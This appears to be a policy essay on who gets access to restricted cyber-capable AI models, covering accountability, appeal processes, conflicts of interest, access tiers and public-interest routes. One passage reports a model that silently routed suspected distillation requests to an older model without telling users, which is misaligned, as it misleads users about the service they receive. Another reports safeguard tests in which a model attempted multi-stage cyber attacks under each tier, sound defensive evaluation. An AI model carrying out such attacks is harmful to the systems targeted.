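*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor, who made the decision, and a forum that the actor has to answer to. The forum might be a parliament, a court, an auditor or even a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

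Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, developed this definition for officials and organisations that exercise public authority in the European Union. Companies don't normally have to justify themselves to customers they refuse. But a developer that restricts a dangerous model is closer to the public bodies Bovens wrote about, because its choice affects which hospitals and water systems can find their security flaws before attackers do.

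The consequences can be informal, such as a damaged reputation, and an ombudsman can often win redress without any power to punish. But the actor must have some obligation to give an account. Bovens therefore does not count transparency alone as accountability, because an organisation can publish a great deal without having to answer anyone's questions. He also excludes consultation, because it gives people influence before a decision but does not make anyone answer for it afterwards.

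| Part of the test | A developer refuses an applicant | A US agency restricts a model |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | No outside body with a defined role | Congress, inspectors general and, within limits, the courts |
| Duty to explain | None to the applicant, unless a contract creates one | Depends on the law the agency uses |
| Questions | Journalists and legislators can ask, but the company can usually decline | Committees can compel testimony, and people can sue for records |
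| Judgement | Mostly public criticism | Hearings, audit reports and court rulings |
| Consequences | Lost reputation or customers | Reversed decisions, budget cuts, dismissals or lost elections |

### How Anthropic handles refusals

Anthropic published only broad criteria for Project Glasswing, such as building or maintaining critical software. The June group also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the announcement did not list. Anthropic has not published an appeal process or an outside audit of its choices.

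Anthropic has not published a full list of recipients, so some names have come from the press. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) repeated a *Financial Times* report that NATO and ENISA had received access, although ENISA was still negotiating its terms. Without a reliable list, a hospital can't point to a similar hospital that received access and ask why Anthropic treated the two differently.

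Anthropic gives much more information to applicants to its Cyber Verification Program (CVP), which covers security work that its safeguards would otherwise block. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the evidence that each kind of applicant needs. To do authorised attack testing, for example, a government team must name its leader and give its approximate size. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and supply one proof of skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Anthropic aims to answer applications for defensive work within two days. It warns applicants for attack testing that meeting the conditions does not guarantee approval.

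An applicant that Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days, which the company recommends if something has changed or the applicant has stronger evidence. But Anthropic promises only an email with a decision or a request for more information, so the applicant may not know which evidence was too weak. A second application also goes back to Anthropic, whereas a proper appeal would go to someone who did not make the first decision and could overturn it. Reapplying is probably faster than an appeal for simple mistakes, such as a broken link or an application from the wrong account.

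Anthropic also reserves the right, "if we see activity that violates our policies", to "review, narrow, or withdraw program access at any time in our sole discretion". Despite the words "sole discretion", this does not give Anthropic a right to drop a customer for no reason. But Anthropic writes the policies, monitors the customer, decides whether there was a violation and chooses the penalty. The programme's rules do not guarantee a warning, a hearing or a review by anyone else.

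Anthropic has good reason to cut off access quickly, because someone may have stolen a customer's password. But a security team responding to an attack can look like an attacker, as Hugging Face's responders found when commercial models refused to analyse their logs. Anthropic could suspend an account at once and still promise to hear the customer's explanation within a day or two.

Anthropic works with the US government to review applications for the most sensitive attack testing. This may improve the vetting, but a rejected applicant may not know whether Anthropic or an official objected, or whom to ask for an explanation.

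Anthropic explains some of its decisions in public. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended holding Mythos back for four months and turning away firms under Chinese control. Such a public defence is useful, but Amodei could choose which decisions to discuss, and he did not have to explain why a particular hospital or agency had failed to get access.

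Congress can also question a company. In November 2025 the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Amodei to testify after hackers used Anthropic's model in an espionage campaign. A committee can subpoena a witness who refuses, so it is a forum in Bovens's sense. But committees have little time and mostly take up prominent incidents, so they are unlikely to examine a company's decision to refuse one applicant access.

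Public criticism can also work quickly. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, the model notified users when it passed a risky request to an older model, unless the request looked like distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one). AI researchers were angry that it made the switch silently in those cases, and within two days Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible, according to the Stimson Center. The researchers had a shared complaint about a public product, whereas an organisation that fails to get early access usually has to complain alone about a decision nobody else can see.

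The hospital would also struggle to find a legal duty that Anthropic owed it. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware as a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over that balance, and the directors owe no such duty to outsiders who would benefit. Negligence law also seldom requires a company to help a stranger. Being left out would not be enough to give the hospital a claim, though it might have one if Anthropic had promised it access or had discriminated unlawfully.

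### Who partners could warn

Quartz reports that Glasswing's contracts at first required partners to keep the flaws they found inside the programme. This mattered most when many organisations used the same software. For example, the contract would have barred a large hospital that found a flaw in its patient-records system from telling smaller hospitals to disconnect the vulnerable part until a patch was ready.

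Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wrote to Amodei asking Anthropic to let partners warn trusted organisations, with appropriate vetting. He also urged OpenAI and other developers to do the same. *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026) includes the full letter.

Gottheimer described the restriction as a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic replied that Glasswing had never had a specific agreement of that kind, but acknowledged that the partners' contracts contained confidentiality terms. According to *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026), the company said partners had asked for these terms before sharing sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them. Those are reasonable grounds for keeping a partner's name and technical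 details secret for a while, but a weaker reason to stop a partner from warning others about a flaw in software they both use.

On 18 May, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic announced that partners could now generally say they were in the programme. They could also share findings, advice, tools and code at their own discretion with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers, the media or the public. They still had to follow the norms of responsible disclosure, so they could not publish details that would help attackers before people had time to install a patch.

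Gottheimer's office credited his letter for the change, but Quartz says he sent it on Monday 18 May, and Anthropic had begun telling partners about the new terms the week before. If both dates are right, the letter did not start the change, although earlier pressure from him or others may have helped.

The new terms permit partners to warn others but do not require them to. Large American banks had good reason to pass findings to community and regional banks that had no access to Mythos, because a failure at one bank can spread to others. A software company has less reason to tell the public about a serious flaw in its own product, especially if customers might leave. It could keep quiet under the new terms unless a law or another contract required it to report the flaw.

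The revision made Anthropic easier to question, because regulators and journalists could now hear about the programme from its partners. A partner could report that the model had found little, or that Anthropic had been slow to help. But partners want to keep their access, which may discourage them from criticising the company that controls it.

Public bodies that sign up for access also have to answer for their contracts. When Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos, one unsettled issue was how far Anthropic could see into EU systems through the model, according to Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“*. The European Parliament could reasonably ask ENISA what it agreed to, and ENISA would find it harder to answer if a developer demanded confidentiality.

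### Conflicts of interest

A decision-maker has a conflict of interest when it has something to gain from one outcome apart from the purpose it is supposed to serve. A decision-maker with a conflict can still choose well, so a claim of favouritism needs separate evidence that the private interest changed the choice.

Anthropic had commercial ties to its first partners. Amazon and Google were long-standing investors, and Microsoft and NVIDIA announced in November 2025 that they would invest too. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to participants through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as its own. All the partners were potential paying customers of Anthropic, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft also competed with it.

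Anthropic's business ties could affect who gets access. It might give access to an investor to keep its support, or to a large customer to win more business. It might also hesitate to help a competitor. Cloud suppliers have some bargaining power because Anthropic needs their computers, while a small utility has nothing comparable to offer.

None of this proves that Anthropic favoured its investors, since a neutral gatekeeper would probably have chosen the same big firms. To test for favouritism, an auditor could compare applicants that are equally important and equally secure. Suppose 20 such applicants had commercial ties to Anthropic and 20 did not, and Anthropic admitted 18 of the first group and only 9 of the second. A gap that large would need an explanation, though it could be an innocent one, such as companies with existing Anthropic accounts being quicker to set up. Nobody outside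 the company can make this comparison without the list of refusals.

Anthropic announced its June expansion the day after it filed confidentially for a public share offering, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic Mythos access to grow four-fold to about 200 Glasswing partners*. This was a conflict of interest, because a larger programme would make the company look more important to investors. But the timing is weak evidence that the offering caused the expansion, because Anthropic had wanted to expand the programme since April and the date may have had more to do with its talks with officials.

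Anthropic has also made choices that seem to cost it money, including turning away the Chinese-controlled firms and delaying the general sale of Mythos. But the delay also brought enormous publicity, so it is hard to tell whether it hurt the company overall.

The share offering gives investors a way to hold Anthropic to account that the hospital lacks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic had made its filing public by late October. Securities law requires such filings to describe important risks to the business, and investors can sue if the company misleads them. They could therefore sue Anthropic for hiding a serious risk in Glasswing that lowered the value of their shares, but not for leaving a public hospital exposed.

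### Checks on agencies

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records and sue if the agency refuses, but it does not cover private companies. The hospital that lost its model could use the Act to request the Commerce Department's emails with Anthropic, but the hospital that Anthropic turned down would have no such right to Anthropic's emails.

The Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified information, confidential business information and some internal discussions. The business exemption is broad. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court applied it to information that a company customarily keeps private and gives the government under an assurance of privacy. A list of Glasswing partners might qualify. A separate statute lets the NSA withhold information about its activities. Requests under the Act are therefore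 likely to reveal least about the NSA, which helps decide which models count as dangerous.

Inspectors general oversee government departments from within. They can demand documents, audit decisions and report to Congress, but they can't reverse a decision. This still fits Bovens's account, because Congress can impose the consequences. The secretaries of defence and homeland security can stop some investigations on national security grounds, though they must tell Congress. Inspectors general also depend on presidents respecting their independence. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

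On 13 May 2026, more than 30 members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), from both parties, raised good questions about access in a letter to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. They asked for a voluntary scheme setting out who is eligible for early access, how developers should vet applicants, what users may do and how they can lose access. They also wanted CISA and other relevant agencies to get access. They asked for a briefing within 30 days and a written response within 45.

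In August five Democratic senators wrote to Cairncross and five other officials about the June suspension (U.S. Senate, 2026). They accepted that the security concern might have been real but objected to decisions that were "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable". They asked whether a company would get notice of a restriction, a chance to offer technical evidence, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal. They also asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from a danger serious enough to justify restricting a model.

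Such letters have no legal force. A committee can issue a subpoena, but the five senators belonged to the minority party, which usually can't do so without help from the majority. Congress can also cut a budget or change the law, though both take much longer than the 18 days the June order lasted.

Courts have more direct power, but unusually little of it extends to export controls. The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets a court set aside an agency decision that is arbitrary or an abuse of discretion, and it requires agencies to seek public comment on many new rules. Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts most export-control functions from those parts of the act. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited a provision of the same export law. If so, a court could not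 simply ask whether the June order was reasonable, as it would with many other agency decisions.

People can still request records under the Freedom of Information Act, which the exemption does not cover, although other confidentiality rules may still protect those records. Companies can also argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the powers Congress gave the agency. Lutnick's order may have been open to the second argument. The Harvard Law Review noted that his letter restricted the models themselves without identifying any controlled information they would produce. The bureau that enforces export rules had previously said that potential access to information did not by itself count as releasing it. No court settled the question before Lutnick withdrew the restrictions.

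An unpublished order is also hard to challenge. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* relied on Anthropic's description because the government had not published the text. The White House's opposition to the smaller expansion in April is even harder to challenge, since it apparently involved no formal order. Anthropic waited, and the organisations that missed out had no decision to challenge in court. The senators also asked how officials would record changes they requested informally.

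Agencies therefore answer to more forums than developers do, but a determined official can avoid many of them by citing national security or relying on a phone call.

### What the laws on advanced AI cover

New laws on advanced AI make developers answer for some safety decisions, but mostly not for their choice of early users. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act imposes separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

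| Law | Main duties of large developers | Rules on who receives early access |
|---|---|---|
| California | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | None |
| New York | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours | None |
| European Union | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents, keep models secure | None |

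California requires a developer's report on a new model to include any general restrictions on its use. A developer could comply by stating that the model is for defensive security work, without naming the users or explaining why it turned others away. Under the EU law, the European Commission can ask for access to a model on the European market to evaluate it. This helps officials check the developer's compliance, but does not entitle ENISA or a hospital to use the model on its own systems.

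The security duties may affect access indirectly, because a developer that has to protect its model would have a legal reason to refuse applicants with poor security. The duties would not explain why it chose one secure applicant over another.

California's law could do more if developers wrote their access rules into their safety frameworks. If a large developer breaks its own published framework, the state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If Anthropic's framework promised every refused applicant a reason within two weeks, the attorney general might be able to enforce that promise. But the law does not require Anthropic to make the promise, and the hospital could not bring the case itself.

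Congress may replace some of these rules. Mowshowitz wrote in October that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would override so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing no bill.

### The critics' arguments

Two weeks after the launch, Tech Policy Press published an essay by Scorah and Petras (2026), *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*. They called Anthropic's decision to warn others "laudable, and warranted", but objected that the named partners included no civil society group, labour union or organisation that holds AI companies to account. Most of the partners they could identify were large companies that stood to gain from AI development. Scorah and Petras run an alliance of accountability groups, so they have an interest in such groups having a larger role. They also acknowledged that the field is fragmented and short of money.

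The case for giving a union Mythos is weak, because a union could not patch Windows. But a union or watchdog could ask why public hospitals were missing from the list, and its income would not depend on Anthropic's answer. By Bovens's definition, a seat in the planning meetings would still only be consultation. To hold Anthropic to account, these groups would also need the right to see how it made its choices and a way to have bad ones reversed.

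Another objection is that even a sensible criterion can force a company to make political judgements. A company that follows the rule "help legitimate defenders first" must decide who counts as legitimate when two rival governments both claim to run a country's power grid, or when an elected ally starts jailing its opponents. It might give access to one side, help both or stay out, and each choice could affect who holds power. Anthropic's staff may understand the model better than any diplomat, but that gives them no authority to decide which government is legitimate.

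This argument is much stronger for foreign governments than for most Glasswing participants. Deciding whether to help the maintainers of a web browser or a video tool first is mainly a technical judgement. The political difficulty would grow if developers admitted more national agencies, because refusing one government after admitting its rival would look like taking sides.

The Stimson Center worries most that restrictions give a few companies and agencies control of AI and leave everyone else more dependent on them. It accepts that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, as the first model of its kind. But it fears that developers with worse intentions could use that precedent to control who gets AI and what answers they receive. It argues that money and attention should go to making systems harder to attack, since similar models will spread anyway.

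The precedent is a reasonable concern, because almost any developer can claim that its newest model is too dangerous to share. Outsiders need some way to check that claim. The length of the restriction also matters. Restricting a model for three months while partners fix their software is very different from restricting it for years and selling access at a high price. Stronger defences would help in either case, but they take time to build, so someone still has to decide who gets the first models.

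Anthropic's defenders can reply that it had to act fast. If attackers would soon have similar tools, a public consultation in April might have used up much of the head start over them. This justifies choosing partners without a long debate, but it is a poor reason not to explain the choice later. Accountability in Bovens's sense comes after the decision, so Anthropic could have admitted Microsoft on the first day and given an auditor its reasons in the summer.

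Publishing every recipient's name could also help attackers. A hacker who wanted Mythos could look for the organisation on the list with the weakest security, a fear the partners raised. The House members had a similar worry about essential software components and warned officials not to publish a "target map". This is a good reason to withhold some names from the public, particularly those of small utilities. Anthropic could still publish how many hospitals or state agencies applied and how many it admitted, or show the full list to a trusted reviewer.

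The hardest objection to answer is that no public body was ready to do better. CAISI and UK AISI can test models, but neither is legally required to hear complaints from applicants whom a developer refuses. The House members asked Cairncross's office to design a fair scheme while officials were complaining that it had blocked civilian agencies from using Mythos. Then in June, Commerce improvised a decision that went badly.

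That is a strong reason not to hand the whole programme to whichever agency is available, but reviewing a refusal requires much less than running the programme. A reviewer would need the application, the criteria and Anthropic's reasons, with expert help on technical points. Courts and auditors already review decisions about medicines and aircraft this way, without having to design either.

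## Ways to give public-interest defenders access

By October 2026, a public hospital or state agency could get help from a model like Mythos in several ways that did not exist when Project Glasswing began. Developers let some defenders use a model directly, paid for others to use one, and gave others only the flaws it found and the patches it wrote. The developer still decides who qualifies in almost all of these arrangements, though both critics and developers have proposed sharing that decision or giving it to others.

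A small utility is a hard test for any of these approaches. Suppose a rural water utility serves 4,000 people and has two IT staff and no security team. It bought its billing software and pump controllers, so it can install updates and change settings but can't rewrite the code. Together, the two employees can spare one working day a week for security.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its existing Cyber Verification Program (CVP), which had given vetted security teams fewer blocks on the company's Opus and Sonnet models. The new CVP has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. Anthropic sets these conditions:

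| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Also authorised attack testing and writing exploits | Also attack testing of critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| User limit | None by default | 75 | 25 |
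| Security controls | A second login check; access keys replaced every seven days | Also phishing-resistant logins, organisation-controlled devices, limits on outgoing connections and background checks | Also single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

To get Defense Access, an organisation proves its identity with details such as its legal name and registration number, describes its security work, and attests that it has the required controls. Individuals may have to show a photo ID and take a live selfie.

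Red Team Access requires more evidence. A company's own attack-testing team must show that the company has a serious security programme, for example through a recognised certificate or a scheme, running for at least a year, that pays outsiders who report flaws. Operators of critical infrastructure can instead cite a security duty that applies to their sector. A testing firm can rely on an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published flaw. A smaller firm with neither needs, among other things, at least two certified testers and a sample of its recent work. These are sensible proofs of skill, but certificates and accreditations cost money, so an established firm can supply them more easily than a charity can. While Anthropic reviews an application for an upper tier, the applicant gets any lower tier it qualifies for.

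Anthropic's software enforces some of the rules. If an organisation in one of the upper tiers exceeds its user limit on Anthropic's developer platform, all its workspaces there lose the extra access until it removes someone. Other controls, such as background checks, rely more on what the organisation tells Anthropic.

Anthropic also retains members' data to look for misuse. This helps with custody but is a problem for public bodies that can't send sensitive data to an outside company, which was the Indian agency's difficulty with Mythos. An organisation that already has an exemption for Anthropic's strongest models can keep it for internal work. Anthropic is also preparing a service that would let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. Until then, most customers of Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for running AI models, can't join CVP because Bedrock doesn't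 yet support human review of safety alerts.

The water utility would probably qualify for Defense Access, which is open to operators of critical infrastructure, and could have it within days. It would gain little in an ordinary week, because Anthropic's generally available models can already sort security alerts and help patch known problems. Defense Access would matter most during an attack, when ordinary safeguards might block the utility's questions as they blocked Hugging Face's. The utility should therefore apply before an attack, but an organisation with no security team is among the least likely to know to do so.

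### How well the tiers separate defence from attack

Anthropic tested the tiers by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt attacks under each set of safeguards. It used CyScenarioBench, a set of 10 challenges in which a model has to plan and carry out a cyber operation with several stages. The model had five attempts at each challenge, which makes 50 trials per tier. Help Net Security reports the results:

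| Safeguards | Trials with a block | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| No CVP access | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds that the model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards, the condition Anthropic used to represent Specialized Access. At that rate, about 34 attacks would have succeeded in 50 trials, and Defense Access stopped roughly 30 of them.

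The four successes would matter more if an attacker could keep trying. With an 8% chance each time, ten independent attempts would give a 57% chance of at least one success. The real chance may be much lower, because all four successes could have come from one easy challenge, and Anthropic might notice an account that was repeatedly blocked.

Anthropic measured only how often attacks succeeded. The ordinary safeguards got a perfect score, but so would a safeguard that refused every request. To find out whether Defense Access separates defence from attack, Anthropic would also need to measure how much legitimate work it allows, for instance by giving the model logs from real break-ins. Anthropic warns approved users that permitted work may still be blocked.

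The model's success rate under Red Team Access was not measurably different from its rate with no safeguards. That tier still blocks some actions, such as deploying ransomware, but none of the 50 trials triggered a block. Anthropic is relying there on knowing who the user is. On this evidence, a thief with a stolen Red Team account would get nearly as much help with an attack as someone using an unprotected model, so login rules and user limits have to prevent most of the misuse that automated blocks prevent in the lower tier.

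### OpenAI's graduated access

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC) in February 2026 with automated identity checks and a limited set of partner organisations. OpenAI added tiers in April, including some for users willing to authenticate themselves as defenders, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*. Gold (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* that officials from the Pentagon, the White House and the Department of Homeland Security tested OpenAI's latest model at a workshop the company held in Washington before opening the scheme to all levels of government later that month.

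In *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI says it assigns access tiers by trust, mission need and defensive impact, and requires stronger vetting and monitoring for more permissive models. If it detects abuse, it can reduce a user's quota, ask for proof of identity again, move the user to a lower tier or remove access.

OpenAI later launched Daybreak, a restricted service for verified defenders. Daybreak Blue uses the company's mainline models for common defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised cyber models for more sensitive work. OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces by September, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

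Some of the best evidence that public agencies can use such access well comes from Europe. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that ENISA used its models to identify four flaws in software used across EU institutions, and that fixes for all four have been published. Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, found six flaws in MikroTik's operating system for network routers. Its researchers tested the findings on real systems and coordinated disclosure with MikroTik, which released fixes. CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed.

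ENISA and the response team for EU institutions also used models from OpenAI and others to review 27 software projects. Maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them. OpenAI selected these examples, and the agencies had experienced staff, so a typical public body might do worse. But both agencies got flaws repaired through ordinary disclosure in code they didn't own, and a rule that gave access only to software owners would have excluded them.

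OpenAI's test of defensive impact puts a rural utility at a disadvantage, because the company prioritises organisations that can protect thousands or millions of others. OpenAI acknowledges that many small utilities, hospitals and school districts can't run these models themselves, and plans to reach them through intermediaries. Automated identity checks can confirm that an applicant works for a utility, but they provide little evidence about whether the utility will keep its account secure.

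### Joint review with the US government

Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Applicants must show that they have authority to test systems such as power grids, and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Officials may know about threats that Anthropic doesn't, and with them involved, a private company no longer decides alone who may rehearse an attack on a power grid.

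The original Glasswing members are exempt from this review for the models they already use. A company that Anthropic picked in April therefore keeps the least restricted access, while a public grid operator that applies now must justify its need and wait with no target date. Reviewing the April recipients by the same standard would remove that advantage, but it would take time that officials could spend on new applicants.

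Foreign public bodies have more reason to worry. American officials would help decide whether a European grid operator could use the tier, and in June the US government barred all foreigners from Mythos 5. Anthropic's programme rules don't name the agency involved, so applicants can't tell from them whether a civilian body or the NSA will see their plans.

None of this directly affects the water utility. Anthropic expects Defense Access to suit most infrastructure operators, including those that only need to protect their own systems.

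### Credits for public bodies

Anthropic's support programme for state, local, tribal and territorial governments offers up to $15 million in credits for using its models. StateScoop reports that smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 each, and that participants can get weekly training and support from Anthropic's technical staff. If every recipient got $100,000, the credits would cover at most 150 governments.

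OpenAI made a much larger offer on 3 September, when it committed $1 billion to subsidised Daybreak access, training and technical support. It gives priority to water and wastewater systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments, community banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers. In April it had planned to start with the financial sector. Between April and September, attackers hit American water systems, and OpenAI responded with up to $1 million in credits and technical help for the affected states and utilities.

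The $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, and the company wants recipients to use it within six months, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026). If a developer normally charges more than its model costs to run, credits cost it less than their face value. Recipients that build their work around Daybreak may have to pay or switch to something else when the offer ends.

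Credits would help the water utility pay for the model, but its larger obstacle is staff time. Its two employees have 26 working days for security in six months. Each flaw takes two days to deal with, including half a day of checking, so they can handle 13, however many the model helps them find. A grant towards a technician's wages might protect the town better than the same amount in credits, but neither programme offers one. OpenAI's training and hands-on help could make up for some of the staff shortage if trainers worked on the utility's own systems.

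### Findings and patches without the model

A developer can also keep the model and share only its output. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that a malicious user with direct access can steer a model towards harm, while someone who can receive only a patch or an alert has far less opportunity. This makes custody easier because the recipient has no model to misuse or lose, although a list of unpatched flaws would still need protection.

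Anthropic made Mythos 5 available in this form on 21 August through Claude Security, its scanning service for business customers. A customer selects its own code and receives a description of each flaw, a severity rating and a suggested fix, which a person must approve. The customer can't use the scan to ask Mythos other questions. The utility owns no code, so it has nothing to submit.

OSS Scanner, part of Anthropic's Cyber Mission, does similar work for open-source projects for free. Core maintainers apply through GitHub, and Anthropic judges each application individually, favouring established projects that matter to infrastructure and users' security. Help Net Security reports that maintainers can specify which inputs the scanner should treat as hostile and how it should rate severity. That could reduce maintainers' complaints about reports based on a misunderstanding of their software.

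Unchecked findings have no 90-day publication deadline, so volunteers aren't rushed to deal with reports that may be wrong, but a report of a real flaw could also go unanswered indefinitely. Projects can pause the reports or leave the scheme. Anthropic also set up a $35 million fund in August for organisations that help maintainers patch flaws and automate scanning, but it too pays in credits. The utility would benefit from either scheme only if its suppliers used the repaired code and sent it an update.

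### Help through suppliers

Most small organisations get their security from outside suppliers, so a developer can reach them by giving those suppliers access to the model. CVP has separate rules for suppliers. Their staff can run Claude for customers as a managed service, but customers may receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. A supplier can also build a defensive product around the model if customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model freely. Each service or product needs its own approval, which takes about a week.

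OpenAI offers a similar route. In August it expanded a programme for security firms, described in its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). By early September, its partners had announced more than 35 products and services that use its cyber models. These products and services are aimed at businesses whose security teams already have such tools.

Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program is closer to what utilities need. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic OSS Scanner cerca i bug nel codice open source* explains that operators can't switch their systems off for repairs and depend on a few providers to install patches, so known flaws remain for years. The programme gives those providers access to Anthropic's strongest models and on-site help from its engineers. The first 11 providers include Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial controllers, the industrial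 security firms Dragos and Nozomi Networks, and consultancies such as Deloitte and PwC.

A good supplier can save the utility more time than a better model would. Suppose a scan reports 40 real flaws, five of them urgent, and the utility again has 26 days over six months:

| Work the supplier does | Flaws the utility repairs | Urgent flaws among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 1 or 2 on average |
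| Checks the findings | 17 | About 2 on average |
| Checks and ranks the findings | 17 | All 5, within eight weeks |

In the first two rows, the staff repair flaws in no particular order. They could rank the flaws by the model's own severity ratings, but those have often been too high. Accurate ranking makes the largest difference in this example, and it requires somebody who knows what would happen if a particular pump stopped.

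The supplier route depends on who already has a contract. The utility may benefit without doing anything if its controllers come from Rockwell Automation, but it may get nothing if a local contractor looks after its computers, and the utility can't apply to make that contractor a partner. Suppliers also choose their customers and set their prices, so an unprofitable town can lose out without anyone formally refusing it.

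Suppliers are also attractive targets, because a single supplier may have access to hundreds of customers' systems. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* warns that using intermediaries shifts more of the oversight risk onto them. It cites the security company Guardz, which found widespread abuse of the remote tools these suppliers use to manage customers' machines. A developer that vets a supplier once and then ignores how it protects its customers would take the same risk Microsoft took with its security partners.

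### Sector centres and CISA

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) collects warnings about attacks, passes them to its members and helps them respond. Its members are thousands of American public bodies, including utilities, public hospitals and schools. Its September pilot with OpenAI gives public-sector and water-system defenders access to Daybreak, guided training and direct help.

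This design suits the rural utility better than anything it could apply for alone. The centre can learn which findings are common, write one set of instructions for a controller that many towns use, and tell a small utility which repair to make first. The centre has no software to sell the utility, and its members can complain together if it overlooks them. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many organisations are in the first group.

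The obvious difficulty is that a centre that loses public funding may come to depend on the developer whose products it recommends. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) notes that the pilot follows changes in federal support for MS-ISAC. Dependence would be less of a problem if a centre chose between several developers' models and a public budget paid for its staff.

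CISA could do similar work on a national scale. Its staff could run a model for utilities that asked for help and send back checked findings, so the developer would have to vet only one organisation. OpenAI's April plan lists CISA-supported programmes as one way to reach small operators, and Trump's June order told the agency to help local utilities get security tools. But this work is still mostly at the planning stage. CISA has lost many of the people it would need, and its own wait for Mythos showed how easily officials elsewhere in government could delay the service. A central record of utilities' security flaws would also need limits on sharing like those in the EU's reporting rules.

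### An independent body

Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run work like Glasswing. Andy Hall, an academic who helped design the Oversight Board that can overrule Meta's decisions about online content, developed a version of the idea in *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*. He wants a body that has its own board and funding, includes every leading developer, and isn't run by Anthropic.

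Hall looks to other industries for evidence that companies can supervise one another. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear utilities set up an institute to inspect their plants, because a disaster at one would turn the public against all of them. He thinks such bodies need four things:

- independent experts to assess the members
- a cost for companies that stay out
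- enough members that rivals can't benefit from staying outside
- a regulator, insurer or court that gives the body's findings some force

Cloud companies could help push developers to take part by selling only the models of those that do. Hall also proposes using an existing American law on deceptive business practices, under which the Federal Trade Commission could act against a developer that publicly promised to follow the body's rules and then broke them. An advertising industry body already works this way and has taken more than 120 compliance actions.

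This method could cover access decisions without a new statute. A developer might promise to give each refused applicant a reason and to accept a reviewer's decision, and the commission could act if the developer broke these promises. But, like California's law, this method would enforce only what the developer chose to promise.

Hall himself warns that a badly designed body could become a cartel that makes new companies beg for permission. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would be especially powerful in his scheme, because they would enforce membership while selling their own AI models. He concentrates on how to test models and restrain developers, so the plan would need further rules on which defenders get access. Reserving board seats for hospitals and utilities would help. The rural utility could hardly spare someone to serve, but an association of small water systems could represent it.

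### A coordinated public process

Vaibhav Garg of Comcast asked for a public and coordinated way of widening access. The established procedure for disclosing software flaws offers a model for how it could work:

1. A developer tells a neutral coordinator, such as CERT/CC, that it plans to restrict a model.
2. The coordinator publishes the order in which different kinds of organisation will get access, with a target date for each.
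3. Owners of widely used software go first, followed by suppliers that install patches, and then response teams and operators.
4. An organisation that thinks the coordinator has overlooked it can ask to join, and gets a written reason if the answer is no.
5. The restriction ends on a set date, or earlier if models on general sale reach the same ability.

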